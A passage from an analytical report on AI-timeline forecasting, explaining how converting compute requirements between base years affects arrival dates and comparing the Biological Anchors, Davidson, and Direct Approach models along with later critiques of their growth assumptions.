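Barnett came closest to a conversion in the same discussion. He noted that Davidson's model and his own estimate used different years' FLOP, but he did not apply his own exchange rate. The same problem arises for anyone who uses one forecaster's requirement in another's model. Barnett noted that users of Epoch AI's forecasting model could easily replace the Direct Approach's requirements with those from Biological Anchors. That model counts algorithmic progress from 2022, so Cotra's 10^35 converts to about 1.3 × 10^34 at the middle rate. Entering 10^35 unchanged would make the requirement about eight times too high.

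## What conversion does to the arrival dates

Converting a forecast to a different base year doesn't change its arrival date if the forecaster converts both the compute requirement and the supply of effective compute. Using a requirement in another model without converting it does shift the date, but usually by only a year or two. Assumptions about how fast compute and algorithms will improve can shift it by decades.

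### Why the factor cancels

With P_t for the physical compute of the largest run, R_a for the requirement in the FLOP of year a, and g for algorithmic progress in OOM a year, a model puts the arrival of TAI in the first year when

```
P_t × 10^(g × (t − a)) ≥ R_a
```

To restate this in the FLOP of year b, the forecaster divides both sides by the conversion factor, 10^(g × (b − a)):

```
P_t × 10^(g × (t − b)) ≥ R_b
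```

Dividing both sides by the same positive number doesn't change which years satisfy the inequality, so the date is the same.

A full simulation may contain other quantities that depend on the base year, and the forecaster has to convert those too. Davidson estimates that running an AGI would take 10^16 FLOP per second with 2020 algorithms, so this figure has a base year, like his training requirement. Epoch AI's forecast limits total algorithmic progress, with a central limit of about 5.2 OOM above the starting level. Starting from a later year leaves less room for improvement before reaching the same limit.

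### From GPT-3 to 10^36 FLOP

GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020, which is 12.5 OOM below a requirement of 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If effective compute grows 2.5-fold (0.40 OOM) a year, it reaches the requirement in 31.5 years, or about 2051. If it grows 10.7-fold (1.03 OOM) a year, it does so in 12.2 years, or about 2032.

The table shows the faster case in two units, with algorithms improving threefold a year and physical compute providing the rest of the growth.

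| Quantity | In 2020 FLOP | In 2023 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | 10^36 | 3.7 × 10^34 |
| GPT-3's training run | 3 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^22 |
| Distance in 2020 | 12.5 OOM | 12.5 OOM |
| Physical compute of the largest run in early 2032 | 1.6 × 10^30 | 1.6 × 10^30 |
| Algorithmic efficiency in early 2032 | about 640,000 | about 24,000 |
| Effective compute in early 2032 | 10^36 | 3.7 × 10^34 |

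Both columns reach the requirement at the same time. The example assumes constant growth, which may not be possible for that long. In *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, Crox estimates that energy could become a serious constraint at about 10^29 physical FLOP, and chip production and data at about 10^30. The run in the table is larger than both thresholds.

Now suppose that the 10^36 was really in 2023 FLOP and a forecaster mistook it for 2020 FLOP. The correct requirement in 2020 FLOP is 27 times higher, or 1.43 OOM. At 10.7-fold growth, developers cover that extra distance in about 1.4 years, so the date should have been 2033 instead of 2032. In general, if effective compute grows by G OOM a year:

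```
error in years = (b − a) × g / G
```

G includes growth in physical compute as well as algorithmic progress, so g / G is less than 1 whenever physical compute is growing. A three-year error in the base year therefore moves the arrival date by less than three years. At Davidson's slower rates, with algorithms improving by 0.12 OOM a year and effective compute growing by 0.40, the error moves the date by 0.9 years.

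This limit assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate before and after the base year. A reader who converts with a measured rate of threefold a year but projects effective compute to grow only 2.5-fold a year would find a difference of 3.6 years.

### The published dates

The published dates below are model outputs and refer to different targets. Epoch AI says its result does not represent its staff's overall views.

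| Model | Target | Median date | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's Biological Anchors | TAI | 2053 | not given by Davidson |
| Davidson's model | automation of all cognitive tasks | 2043 | 2029 to 2100 or later |
| Davidson's model with a median requirement of 10^31 FLOP | automation of all cognitive tasks | 2033 | 2027 to 2054 |
| Direct Approach | TAI | 2029 | 2025 to 2084 |

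Conversion can't explain any of the ten years between Cotra's and Davidson's medians, because their compute requirements are the same. Davidson attributes about six years to AI systems that speed up research and economic growth before AGI arrives, and about two to faster growth in the share of world output spent on a training run. Allowing AI systems to make up for a smaller training run by thinking longer brings his best-guess date forward by about five years. Other parts of his model delay AGI, so these effects can't simply be added together.

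Davidson also compared the two models at fixed requirements:

| Requirement (2020 FLOP) | Cotra's model, TAI | Davidson's model, full cognitive automation |
|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10^36 | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10^39 | 2062 | 2050 |

A millionfold increase in the compute requirement delays the arrival date by 19 years in Cotra's model and 12 in Davidson's. The 12-year figure understates the effect of raising the requirement alone, because Davidson also widened the gap between 20% and full automation from three orders of magnitude to six. With a wider gap, useful AI arrives earlier relative to AGI and has more time to speed up research.

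These results allow a rough estimate of how much the uncertain base year of Davidson's requirement affects the arrival date. Lowering his median requirement by five OOM brings the median date forward by 9.6 years, or about two years per OOM. Treating a 2020 requirement as a 2022 one overstates it by 0.24 to 0.9 OOM, depending on the rate of algorithmic progress, which makes the date roughly half a year to two years too late.

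### Cotra's requirement in the Direct Approach

The median in Epoch AI's Direct Approach is 24 years earlier than Cotra's, and its lower compute requirement explains only a small part of the difference. The forecast starts in 2023 with a $61 million run at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, or about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. At the central rates, spending roughly triples each year and algorithms improve by 0.27 OOM a year. If hardware price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, as Cotra assumed, and specialised hardware adds 0.1 OOM a year, effective compute grows by about 0.96 OOM a year. It reaches the rescaled central requirement of 8 × 10^31 FLOP in about 2029, which matches the published median.

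Cotra's central requirement of 10^35 FLOP converts to about 1.3 × 10^34 in the 2022 FLOP that this forecast uses. At the same rates, effective compute reaches that level in about 2033, twenty years before her own median. This is a rough calculation from central values, not a run of the full model. It includes the forecast's limit on spending, which has a central value of about $165 billion and takes effect around 2030, after which growth falls to about 0.5 OOM a year.

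Entering Cotra's 10^35 without converting it would delay the date by nearly two years, to about 2035. A unit mistake causes a longer delay after spending reaches its limit because algorithmic progress then makes up more of the remaining growth. The limit also helps explain the long upper tail of Epoch AI's distribution. Developers reach a low requirement while spending is still growing quickly, but their progress toward a high one is much slower near the end.

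### Forecasting-tournament inputs

The Direct Approach's median arrival date has moved from 2036 to 2029. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute recorded the 2036 median under an earlier set of defaults. Their description of algorithmic progress matches one that Epoch AI replaced at the end of July 2023. Epoch AI rescaled the compute requirement on the same day, so the 2036 figure probably predates that change. In October 2023 Epoch AI raised its range for annual spending growth from 34–91% to 146–246% and also raised its range for algorithmic progress. The move to 2029 therefore reflects both a lower requirement and faster growth.

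Hadshar and the institute tested the effect of growth separately. They took forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting competitions) and 89 experts made predictions until October 2022. They put the tournament's forecasts of spending and algorithmic progress into the Direct Approach and left the compute requirement alone, since the tournament had not asked about it. The results are averages of five runs:

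| Inputs | Annual growth in spending | Median date for TAI | Probability by 2050 | Probability by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's defaults at the time | 34% to 91% | 2036 | 70% | 76% |
| Experts | 5.7% to 19.5% | 2052 | 49% | 65% |
| Superforecasters | 6.4% to 11% | 2065 | 38% | 53% |

With the compute requirement unchanged, the median arrival date moved by 16 years using the experts' inputs and 29 years using the superforecasters'. Spending growth had the largest effect, closely followed by algorithmic progress. The starting level of spending mattered little, since the superforecasters' estimate of $35 million and Epoch AI's $60 million differ by less than a quarter of an order of magnitude.

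These dates don't represent what the forecasters believed. When asked directly, superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance of TAI by 2070 and experts gave 16%, with TAI defined as world output rising more than 15% above its previous annual peak. Both groups probably would not have accepted the model's other assumptions.

The tournament's forecasts of algorithmic progress may also be a poor guide to progress in general. The question was about the efficiency of image classifiers, and some forecasters expected little change partly because nobody had submitted new results to OpenAI's public leaderboard, which does not mean that algorithms had stopped improving. On spending, Crox uses later data from Epoch AI to estimate growth in training costs at about 2.5-fold a year, well above the tournament's ranges and the defaults that Hadshar tested.

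### Faster growth and a lower requirement in Davidson's model

The interactive version of Davidson's model gives an arrival date of about 2040. Crox tested faster growth and his lower requirement of 2 × 10^32 FLOP separately against that baseline.

| Version | Full economic automation |
|---|---|
| Original settings | about 2040 |
| Faster growth only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
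| Both changes | late 2028 |

Lowering the requirement brings the arrival date forward by about eight years at the original growth rates and six at the faster ones. The shift is smaller with faster growth because developers cover each order of magnitude in less time. If the original requirement was in 2020 FLOP, the change of unit accounts for between half a year and two years of the eight.

He changed the model's inputs, raising annual growth in the share of the world's AI chips used for training from about 55% to 150%, and annual growth in researchers and compute for software research to 140%. He left the model's returns at 1.25, so 2.4-fold annual growth in these software inputs produces threefold annual algorithmic progress. Davidson had estimated that assuming faster software progress would bring AGI forward by two to five years.

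Crox also gives a date of 2030, an average over his scenarios that he calculated partly outside the interactive model. Full automation arrives by the end of 2026 in the aggressive scenario, in 2027 or 2028 in the central one, and around 2035 in the conservative one.

### How much algorithmic progress explains

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, concluded in 2026 that the main error in Biological Anchors was its low estimate of algorithmic progress (30% a year instead of 200%). In his account, Cotra and Davidson estimated spending and hardware prices nearly correctly, and correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's date very close to current expectations.

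Alexander has effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year in the forecasts and 10.7-fold in reality, whereas Crox gives about 2.5-fold and 12-fold.

Crox's notes and appendix explain most of the difference. His 2.5 is for the original settings of Davidson's interactive model. In those settings, the share of world output spent on computing grows by 19% a year, the share of that computing used for training by 54.75%, world output by 3%, and software inputs by about 18%, with the same software returns of 1.25. Compounding these as yearly increases gives about 2.3-fold growth a year, and treating them as continuous rates gives about 2.7-fold.

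Hardware prices barely improve in those settings. If the compute a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years, as Cotra assumed, the 2.5 figure would become 3.3. Alexander counts hardware prices as a separate factor, which probably explains most of the gap between 2.5 and 3.6.

Both observed figures include threefold algorithmic progress. They differ only in physical compute, which grows 3.6-fold a year for Alexander and about fourfold for Crox. Crox points out that Epoch AI's estimates for spending and hardware don't multiply to its estimate for total compute. Spending growth of 2.6-fold and hardware gains of 35% give 3.5-fold growth, but Epoch AI's estimate for the total is 4.6-fold. Alexander multiplies separate components, so his figure for physical compute is closer to the lower number.

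Applying both sets of figures to the gap between GPT-3 and 10^36 FLOP shows how much they affect the diagnosis. For this comparison, Crox's original growth factor of 2.5 is the product of roughly twofold growth in physical compute and 1.25-fold growth in software.

| Growth rates used | With Alexander's figures | With Crox's figures |
|---|---|---|
| As originally expected | 2042 | 2051 |
| Only algorithmic progress corrected | 2033 | 2036 |
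| Only physical compute corrected | 2038 | 2037 |
| Both corrected | 2032 | 2031 |

Algorithmic progress is the larger error with both Alexander's and Crox's figures. With Alexander's, correcting it alone removes nine of the ten years of error, as he argues. In Crox's version of Davidson's model, correcting it alone removes 15 of the 20 years, but correcting physical compute alone removes 14. The choice between the observed rates of 10.7 and 12 hardly matters, because they give dates within a year of each other.

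TAI has not arrived, so Alexander can only compare Cotra's date of 2053 with current forecasts. He considers it implausible because those forecasts mostly range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. One reader of his essay suggested that assuming faster algorithmic progress might not have changed Cotra's conclusion, because social pressure could have led her to adjust other parameters until the date seemed reasonable again.

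Alexander also quotes an earlier criticism by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did. Hobbhahn thought her model was overconfident because it used single values for how fast algorithms improve and hardware prices fall. Her wide distribution of compute requirements did not make up for this, and the model gave less than a 10% chance of an arrival date as early as today's median forecast.
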